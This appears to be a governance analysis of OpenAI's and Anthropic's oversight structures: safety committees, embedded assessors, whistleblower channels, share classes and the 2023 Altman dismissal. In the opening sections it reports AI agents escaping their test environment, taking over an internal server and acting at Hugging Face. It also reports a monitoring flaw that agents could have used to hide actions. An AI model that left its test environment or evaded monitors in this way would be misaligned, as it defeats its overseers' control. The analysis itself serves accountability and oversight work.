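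OpenAI's monitoring also had a gap like the one in the hypothetical report. The systems that read its models' reasoning covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. A director who was told, accurately, that OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the monitoring covered the tests.

OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI for six days. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the report. But reading 70,000 messages and files at ten seconds each would take about 194 hours, and three people working eight-hour days have only 144 hours in six days. They gave much of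 the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated significantly worse than human researchers'.

The investigation also covered too short a period to explain the failure to report upward. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only July 7 to 13. Redwood Research gives the dates as June 26 to July 13. Both periods leave out late May, when an OpenAI team first saw the problem. The narrow scope made sense for a study of how the agents behaved, but a board would also want to know what happened to the May observation. OpenAI wrote in August that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

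### When the committee found out

The earliest public sign that the SSC knew about the incident came on July 24, three days after OpenAI's announcement. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that OpenAI was conducting its review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee." OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed when it first told the committee.

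It is also not publicly known whether the committee heard about the May sighting, the June alert, the server takeover that responders found on July 5, or the decision to restart the tests. In its technical report, OpenAI says that teams reported regularly to executive leadership once they understood the scale of the problem. Its August summary does not mention the committee. The leaders of the July 5 response knew that agents had taken control of an internal server, and that alone was reason enough to call the committee's chair, even if they did not understand the message board well enough to explain it to the directors.

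A rule that the chief executive must keep the board informed would not have helped much here, because the information seems to have stopped at a lower level. The board could instead require the chief executive to enforce a rule like this one:

> Anyone who confirms that a model has left its test environment must tell the safety lead on duty within an hour. The safety lead must tell the committee chair within 24 hours. Nobody may restart the test until someone outside the team running it has read every earlier report about the same model or server and written down why a restart is safe.

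Under this rule, the chair would have heard around May 27, about 45 days before agents ran commands at Hugging Face. Someone would also have had to read what the on-call staff found in June before the July 7 restart. Any rule written after an accident will catch that accident, and this one would also produce false alarms, though their number may be manageable. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that 80 incidents showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Even if all 80 happened in 2026, the chair would have received fewer than two calls a week.

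OpenAI is clarifying its rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. The last of these directly addresses the July 7 mistake. OpenAI hasn't published the full plan, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has to call the SSC.

### Staff who work for the committee

A call to the chair helps only if the chair can act on it. In September, Not For Private Gain said there was no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group, although it had hired people to make grants and run its operations. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Not For Private Gain questioned whether part-time directors could oversee the company's safety decisions on their own, especially after so many incidents.

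In September, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and would be a nonvoting observer on OpenAI Group's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and has evaluated advanced models for the US government. This experience should help him notice when a monitoring report leaves out some of the test runs.

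Christiano's appointment addresses only part of the criticism. He also has a government job, so the committee has gained another part-time member. In that job, he will stay out of matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. The Foundation mentioned no supporting staff when it announced the appointment. A director can ask for the June alerts, but someone has to read the alerts every week, even when nothing seems wrong.

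The Foundation can afford to employ analysts. Five at $1 million each would cost $5 million a year, or 0.5% of the $1 billion in grants that it pledged over a year. Deciding who should employ them is harder. OpenAI Group must provide the Foundation with staff, but analysts on loan from the company would eventually return to the managers they had criticized, so the Foundation should hire, pay and promote them itself.

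### Assessors inside the company

Outside assessors don't depend on the developer for promotion, but the developer usually controls what they see and publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR published it on June 26, the day OpenAI's agents took over the internal server. METR was testing the model through the interface that OpenAI gave it and could not see what was happening in the company's own tests.

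An embedded assessor works inside the developer's offices and can see more. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from July 21 to August 11 to examine its monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify this. OpenAI received 61 pages, and the public received a broad summary. It is not public whether the SSC received the 61 pages.

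In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access," and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Both companies also agreed to independent assessments in an accord with the White House. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said in October that METR had started work at the company. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

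The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest public terms.

| | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December | Six people, with no public end date |
| Access | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected alignment tests | Tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams |
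| Talking to staff | Employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available | Anthropic encourages staff to treat the team like colleagues |
| Publication | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | One report, with redactions and nothing about internal-only models | No prior approval; Anthropic may ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data |

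The Anthropic column draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. UA.News adds that METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified. METR is so far the only assessor in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Assessors in the middle tier see less than METR, but they may also publish without Anthropic's approval. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

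METR also works at OpenAI, where it has the narrower task of looking for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire studies how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so directors can expect it to be the least useful check on management.

Transluce has the clearest route to the directors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the SSC will receive its complete, unredacted findings. A dispute over access or redactions goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the SSC. If that fails, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The other assessors may have similar rights, and all of them should, because a company's legitimate reasons for keeping trade secrets from the public don't justify keeping them from its own directors.

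It is unclear whether METR also reports directly to Anthropic's board or to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The directors can read whatever METR publishes, but they would do better to get the full version first. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for fixes before publishing. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but the board should hear about the flaw while managers are still fixing it.

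Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, notes that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support the article's main point.

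OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. This helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for. In June, an assessor investigating the message board would have needed to find the team that had seen it in May, most likely through chat records or an unplanned conversation.

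Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Directors will learn a good deal from the assessors' examination of models, training and monitors, but a board that has set limits on management mainly needs to know whether management obeyed them. Internal auditors could check that, and so could METR at Anthropic, since Amodei has pledged that embedded evaluators will verify adherence to safety commitments.

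In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small for that job and too close to the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline the audit, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Embedded evaluators also lack the legal authority of the supervisors who work inside large banks, to whom Amodei had compared them. The board can partly make up for this by requiring management to get its consent before ending or narrowing an assessment.

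### What employees can report

Employees saw the message board weeks before anyone outside OpenAI could have. Employees are often the earliest source of bad news and have the most to lose by reporting it. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to give employees who work on the most serious risks an anonymous way to report a danger inside the company. The developer must update the employee who made the report every month and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director whom the report accuses.

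At OpenAI, the law probably requires these reports to go to the directors of OpenAI Group, which develops the models. The SSC belongs to the Foundation, and neither Kolter nor Christiano is a director of OpenAI Group. The Foundation should therefore require that the committee receive every report directly. Quarterly reporting is also slow. If an employee had reported the message board on May 26, the company could have waited until late August to tell its directors.

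Legal protection may not be enough to persuade staff to speak. This fall, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason was that the three had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair, but Mowshowitz expects the firings to make other employees more cautious with assessors.

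Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what an employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumors, but an employee who knows of a problem that left no written trace has little chance of getting it into a public report. The SSC could offer that employee a private conversation with one of its members, without telling management who asked.

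## Choosing and removing the directors

An employee can raise a concern with a director in private, but what the director does about it may depend on who can remove that director. Whether a written limit survives also depends on who holds that power. Suppose a board of seven adopts the biology limit by five votes to two. Anyone who can replace two of the five with opponents of the limit can get it repealed by four votes to three without breaking any rule. The threat of removal is often enough, because directors who want to keep their seats avoid decisions that would get them removed.

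### OpenAI's Class N stock

The OpenAI Foundation held about a quarter of OpenAI Group after the restructuring, but it elects every director. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, trace this power to the certificate of incorporation. The certificate gives the Foundation most of the votes in any election of directors as long as it keeps one share of Class N stock, even if it sells nearly everything else it owns.

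The Foundation can also remove any director. The other stockholders can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months, or two directors on a board of seven, if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree. At the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, and other investors and staff held 47%. If votes follow those stakes, removing a director takes about 49 of those 74 percentage points, so the other investors and staff could not do it without Microsoft. Even a successful vote would achieve little, because the Foundation could immediately fill the empty seats with people who hold the same views.

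The Foundation's directors choose their own successors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware expect the directors to use their power over OpenAI Group's board to serve the mission. Fried and Reiter think the states could intervene if the Foundation kept directors who worked against the mission, but doubt that the states have the will, money or political strength to do it well.

The arrangement may not survive OpenAI's own stock market listing, which the company is expected to explore as early as next year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). In Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026), Jesse Fried says that if investors balk at the structure, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the agreement.

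### Two boards with mostly the same members

In spring 2026 the Foundation had eight directors: Bret Taylor (chair), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board, which had no other members. The Foundation could dismiss OpenAI Group's directors, but those directors made up seven of the eight people who would vote on it.

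OpenAI says the overlap is meant "to avoid fragmented governance." Two separate boards could give the chief executive contradictory instructions, and a Foundation board without close knowledge of the business might misjudge it. But the overlap also makes removal less likely, because directors rarely vote to remove themselves.

Paul Christiano's appointment in September gave the Foundation a second director with no vote at OpenAI Group, about a month before the restructuring agreements required a second. Unless other directors have joined or left since the spring, the Foundation now has nine directors and OpenAI Group has seven. The seven, who sit on both boards, can still outvote Kolter and Christiano at the Foundation. If three of them gave up their OpenAI Group seats and the Foundation replaced them there with outsiders, five of the Foundation's nine directors could judge the company without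 judging their own work.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has a similar overlap. When OpenAI made it an independent committee in September 2024, its members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. If all four still serve, Christiano is the fifth member, and three of the five are directors of OpenAI Group, the company whose releases the committee can stop. The OpenAI Foundation describes Christiano as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. The committee will need at least one more such member before it can outvote OpenAI Group's directors.

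Outsiders also dispute how independent the directors are. Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent. An independent director cannot be an employee or manager, or have a relationship or interest that, "in the determination of the PBC Board," could compromise their judgment. The directors therefore decide whether their own colleagues qualify. OpenAI treats every director except Altman as independent.

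A stricter judge might not consider three of the directors independent. Taylor has his own AI customer-service company, Sierra. D'Angelo co-founded Quora, whose Poe app sells access to models from OpenAI and its competitors. Ogunlesi co-founded Global Infrastructure Partners, which invests in data centers. None of this is improper, and a board needs some business experience. But if those three didn't count as independent, only three of the seven directors would, one short of a majority. If OpenAI explained its decisions about independence in its annual report, as Not For Private Gain has asked, outsiders could see whether the board considered these interests and why it thought them harmless.

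D'Angelo belonged to the board that dismissed Altman in 2023 and has served ever since, so Gioino overstates the case in writing that Altman himself selected the current board.

### Directors whom investors cannot remove

The mission guardians in Fried and Reiter's paper are accountable only to themselves. Most critics expect guardians to do too little, because founders, investors and staff with shares press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much, hurting both investors and the mission.

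The main example is Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disagreements privately for about twenty years. In July 2021, against Unilever's wishes, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract because they thought selling there was inconsistent with the mission. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever investments. In 2022, despite the directors' decision, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls.

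The two authors see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed attempt to dismiss Altman. The damage at Unilever is hard to measure. Gioino reports that its shares lost more than a fifth of their value in six months, but Unilever also made an unpopular bid for another company's consumer health business during that period. Fried has worked as an expert witness in a case connected to one of the disputes in the paper. Still, the Ben & Jerry's case shows that a board can stay quiet for two decades and then change, because successors may not share the founders' judgment.

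Fried and Reiter don't expect OpenAI's present directors to do anything so drastic. Competitors have caught up, so holding back OpenAI would protect the public less than it once might have. Engineers could take an abandoned project to another company. The Foundation's directors also decide which causes receive its money, and they will have more to give away if OpenAI Group does well. These are good reasons to expect the directors to be cautious about hurting investors, but also to worry that they will do too little about safety.

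A board can lower the risk of overreacting by giving its guardians modest powers as well as drastic ones. Guardians who can only dismiss the chief executive must either cause a crisis or do nothing. The SSC, for example, can ask for two more weeks of tests, which few employees would quit over.

### The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board

Anthropic gave its guardians, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), less power than OpenAI gave its own. The LTBT elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. It can have up to five trustees. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, they have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, receive no shares and often attend board meetings, Weinberg and Pau (2026) report in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders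 as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

When Anthropic went public, the trust had four members:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a research institute
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist and former dean of science, whose appointment CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported in October

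Anthropic chose the first five trustees in 2023, and only Shah is still serving. Paul Christiano, another of the five, now helps oversee OpenAI. The serving trustees choose new ones after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Each term lasts one year, so a trustee who loses the others' support can lose the seat quickly.

According to an article by the lawyers who designed the trust, in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trustees may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse, for example, to protect confidential customer information or when the burden of meeting the request would clearly far outweigh the benefit. The right is broad, but using it depends on the trustees knowing what to request.

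The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It has to persuade the directors it elected, or replace them. It also lacks the Foundation's power to block a sale of the company, though Anthropic must notify it before certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. The certificate that Fried and Reiter examined required five days' notice, which is enough time to object but hardly enough to find, vet and appoint new directors.

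The trust's majority on the board has two protections. First, under the certificate Fried and Reiter describe, the number of directors cannot change without the trust's consent, unless the board is growing and the trust elects at least half of the new directors. If Anthropic added four seats, the trust would elect at least two of them, giving it six out of eleven. Second, the trust's directors no longer need outside support for certain decisions, according to loops. Those decisions used to require the support of either 61% of the directors or one particular director elected by investors, and the trust's four directors out of seven made up only 57%. Loops reports that the certificate as Anthropic amended it in September 2026 no longer contains that requirement.

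loops counts both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, as elected by the trust, which could therefore replace them if they ignored a danger. Fried and Reiter had listed Liddell among the stockholders' directors and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, among the trust's. Anthropic could easily settle this by publishing which seat each director holds. It matters because a president elected by the trust would be an odd choice to check management, since she is part of it.

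Neither committee member is an AI researcher, and the committee is not publicly known to have the SSC's power to halt a release. Daniela Amodei also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Stock exchange rules normally require such a committee to be independent, but KSL reports that Anthropic is using an exemption for companies with a controlling stockholder, here the trust.

### Five classes of stock

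Anthropic described five classes of stock in the prospectus for its November 2026 listing. They separate ownership from control almost completely.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote a share and 49.9% of the total between them | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total from one share | No |
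| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing the trust's directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

"General matters" include electing the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Founder LLC's 50.1% stays the same however many new shares Anthropic issues. It would stay the same even if Amazon sold its stock, which would convert those shares to Class A and give them votes.

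The founders need the Class F share because they own so little of the company. Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, holds 1.3%, and the others hold about as much, so the seven together own roughly 9%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. After those gifts, they would own about 2% but still control 50.1% of the general vote.

In Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, an employee's votes in Class E depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Someone who pledged 10,000 shares would have about ten times as many votes as a colleague who pledged 1,000. This gives the most influence to employees who have given up the most money, and so have less to gain from a high share price. They may still trust their managers more than they trust the trustees.

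### When the founders disagree or leave

Each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. While all seven remain, a decision takes four votes, so the two Amodei siblings together need the support of at least two other founders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts this with SpaceX, where Elon Musk controls the company alone.

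If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share follows the Class A vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Suppose three founders support a candidate for the board, three oppose her and one abstains. If Class A holders vote 60% to 40% against her, Founder LLC's votes split the same way, and she loses by that margin. A split among the founders gives public investors power they otherwise lack, which should encourage the founders to settle their differences before the vote.

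The arrangement ends if too many founders leave. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins once fewer than three founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row. Anthropic then cancels the Class F and Class E stock without payment. If a fifth founder left on January 1, 2030, the transition would begin on April 1, 2030, and end on June 25, 2031.

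After that, Class A holders would have all the general votes, but KSL reports that the board would divide into three groups with three-year terms. A hostile investor would have to win several elections in different years to replace every director the trust does not elect. The trust's stock has no expiration date, so the trust would still elect the majority. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. He also thinks the founders will stay in charge for a very long time, in which case the date may not matter much.

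### A dispute over the chief executive

If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei while all seven founders wanted him to stay, each side would try to use the votes it controls.

| Decision | Votes that count | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Electing a director to one of the other three seats | 50.1% for Founder LLC, 49.9% for Class A | The founders, even if every outside investor votes against them |
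| Replacing the chief executive | Seven directors, with one vote each | The trust's four directors, if they agree and all four seats are full |
| Changing the trust's rights without its consent | A supermajority of stockholders | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

The founders can fill their three seats with Amodei's supporters, but the four directors chosen by the trust can still dismiss him by four votes to three. If one of the four refuses, the trustees can replace that director and the board can vote again.

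Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trust still had not replaced him in early October. The trust was important because it had the right to elect a majority of the board, four directors out of seven, but for at least four months it had only three out of six. At that time Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He would have had one in a vote on his own job, so a tie would have left him in place. On most other questions, his vote would have decided a tie.

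If the trust's directors did dismiss Amodei, the founders' remaining option would be to change the trust. The lawyers who designed it described three ways to do so. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees, and the required supermajority grows over time.

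The founders' 50.1% is not a supermajority on its own. Mowshowitz writes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help, which seems to be one of the main uses of the Class E votes. The certificate that loops examined before the listing gave stockholders no way to override the trust, so loops concluded that any such power had to come from the trust agreement, which was not public.

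The size of the required vote strongly affects how easily the founders could overrule the trust. If they need half of the employees' votes, they could probably do it in a week, but if they need nine-tenths, a few hundred worried researchers might be able to stop them.

### Is the trust too weak?

The best-known criticism comes from a 2024 post on the website AI Lab Watch. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown publicly that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The post also warns that a trust agreement could unintentionally leave the trustees powerless, because it is hard to design a body that can resist people with so much money at stake.

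Anthropic's outside lawyers, who designed the arrangement, call the stockholders' power a "failsafe." The trust was new and nobody knew how trustees would act, so investors needed some protection in case the trustees behaved badly. Raising the required vote over time was meant to strengthen the trust as the technology became more powerful. Anthropic hoped that trustees with no financial interest would give directors a reason to balance profit against the public benefit at the most important moments. The lawyers also fairly describe the arrangement as a "modest experiment."

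Fried thinks the failsafe makes the trust workable because trustees who know that investors can remove them will steer the company without going too far. He and Reiter also doubt that investors would use this power if humanity were really in danger, since the investors would be in danger too and would face public anger.

That argument works best when everyone can see the danger. The hard cases resemble OpenAI's Astra release, where the tests were ambiguous and an outside evaluation was unfinished. Trustees who wanted to wait would have had no proof of danger, and stockholders could have in good faith thought them unreasonable.

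The listing also changed who has power over the trust. In the spring, Fried and Reiter expected the threat to come from investors. Now the public can't outvote the founders, and Amazon and Google have no general votes. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees can overrule the trust. This protects the trustees from outside investors but not from the managers they are supposed to supervise. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how quickly employees can rally around a chief executive.

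The trust may also be too slow. In August 2026 it was down to three trustees, and the seat Kreps had left was also empty. Finding people with the right knowledge and no financial interest in one of the world's most valuable companies must be difficult, and a bad appointment could do more harm than a late one. But the trust may have five days to respond to a major deal, so it should keep a list of vetted candidates. It could also adopt a rule that a trustee temporarily fills any board seat that has been empty for 30 days.

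Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the trust in January and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. But other trustees now know that they could get a senior job there, which may tempt them to be lenient. The trust could remove that temptation by barring trustees from working for Anthropic for two years after they leave.

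Mowshowitz thinks the trustees' expertise makes the trust look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. The four trustees know a great deal about global health, national security, economics and physics, which matter when a model might help someone make a weapon. But none of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, and the empty fifth seat would be a good place for someone who is.

### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

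At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, founders with extra votes can choose the whole board. The founders' stock at Meta and Alphabet carries ten votes a share, so a founder needs only a little over 9% of the voting shares for a majority if all the others carry one vote each. Weinberg and Pau report that Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta but controls more than half of its votes. SpaceX gave Musk stock with extra votes before it listed in June 2026.

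A safety limit at these companies therefore lasts only as long as the founder wants it to. Other stockholders can complain, but they can't win a vote without the founder. For example, The Straits Times reports that Meta for years resisted stockholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the same subject.

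Founder control also has advantages. A founder who cares about safety can accept a costly delay without fearing dismissal, while a chief executive with scattered stockholders might not dare to. Investors don't seem to have suffered either. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that since 1980, newly listed technology companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. The figures don't show that founder control caused the gains, because founders of promising companies may be better able to demand extra votes.

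Anthropic's founders have less power than Zuckerberg or Musk, because they elect three directors rather than the whole board and must agree among themselves. But their votes are harder to lose, because they could give away 98% of their stock and keep the same 50.1% of the votes, while Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall if he gave away most of his stock.

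## Enforcing a limit that has been broken

At Meta or SpaceX, a founder who breaks one of the board's limits can replace the directors who object. At the other developers, the board can punish a breach. If it doesn't, stockholders, public authorities and a few outsiders can go to court. The board can act within hours without a judge, while those who sue usually have to prove more and wait much longer.

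### What the board can do itself

Suppose the hypothetical developer with the biology limit launches its model on March 3 after 430 of the required 500 hours of testing, and no exception applies. The directors can, by majority vote, order the chief executive to withdraw the model until the laboratory finishes the other 70 hours.

The directors then have to decide whether to punish anyone. If the chief executive added up the testers' hours in a way the rule reasonably allowed, the board should rewrite the rule and impose no penalty. A chief executive who knew the hours were short deserves a penalty. One who also hid the shortfall should be considered for dismissal, because the board depends on the same person's reports for every other limit. Writing these consequences down in advance helps, because the directors will find it much harder to punish the person responsible after a successful launch.

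Microsoft has tried cutting pay, which seems a sensible middle course. In 2024, after hackers linked to China had broken into its email service, chief executive Satya Nadella asked the board to reduce his cash bonus. He received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose to $79 million because of stock awards, so the cut was less than 7% of what he would have earned.

Pay is an even weaker tool against founders. Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 a year, and Altman received no stock in OpenAI's restructuring. Amodei's 1.3% of Anthropic is worth far more than any bonus. Pay works better on executives below the founders, such as the head of research who decided to restart a test. A board would need its own rule for recovering bonuses after a safety breach, because the rule American stock exchanges impose covers only bonuses based on accounts that the company later had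 to correct.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The nonprofit's board then had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he compiled a 52-page document of evidence of what he considered Altman's dishonesty, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*.

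On Friday, November 17, the board dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (OpenAI, 2023). It said he had hindered the directors' work by not being "consistently candid" with them, but it gave no example. The board also removed Brockman as its chair but expected him to stay on as president. Fortune (2023) reported that he resigned within hours.

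Pressure built over the weekend. Investors wanted Altman back, and employees had reason to worry because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. When Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad," according to trial evidence in Fortune (2026). The remaining directors meanwhile discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Late on Sunday they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video service Twitch.

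Good Morning America recounts that Microsoft then announced it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. Microsoft was also ready to take other OpenAI staff, so nearly everyone at OpenAI could now threaten to leave without risking unemployment. Sutskever, afraid that the company would collapse, said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal and voted to reinstate Altman. The board agreed on November 21 to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined.

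### The review and the trial

In December the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, oversaw the investigation. OpenAI published only a summary of it.

According to the summary, the old board had described its reasons accurately. It acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not over product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It moved quickly and did not warn important stakeholders, make a full inquiry or give Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion," but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal."

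That last finding matters less than it might seem, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts without showing that it had no alternative. On the legal question, the review found in favor of the directors who had lost their seats.

At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

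Murati also described something close to a broken limit. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board's review. Murati testified that this was incorrect and that she did not think he was telling the truth. If she is right, WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety was less clear than the summary suggests, because Altman's statement was about whether a safety rule applied.

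Quartz (2026) reports that Altman called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had offered him little justification. Sutskever and Murati both now run competing AI companies, so their testimony calls for some caution, but Sutskever also holds OpenAI stock that he valued at about $7 billion and had a lot to lose by damaging the company. The jury did not decide whose account to believe.

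### A complete power that was hard to use

The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make 700 employees keep working or investors keep funding the company. WilmerHale found that they had not expected the dismissal to destabilize the company. In hindsight, that was their biggest mistake, and more legal power would not have corrected it.

A better-prepared board might have kept its decision in place. It could have put Altman on leave while outside lawyers investigated, which would have addressed the complaint that the process was hasty. It could also have chosen a successor who had agreed to stay, and prepared an explanation with two or three examples, because employees who hear only that the chief executive was not candid cannot judge whether the board is right. These steps would not have guaranteed success, and an investigation would have given Altman time to organize too.

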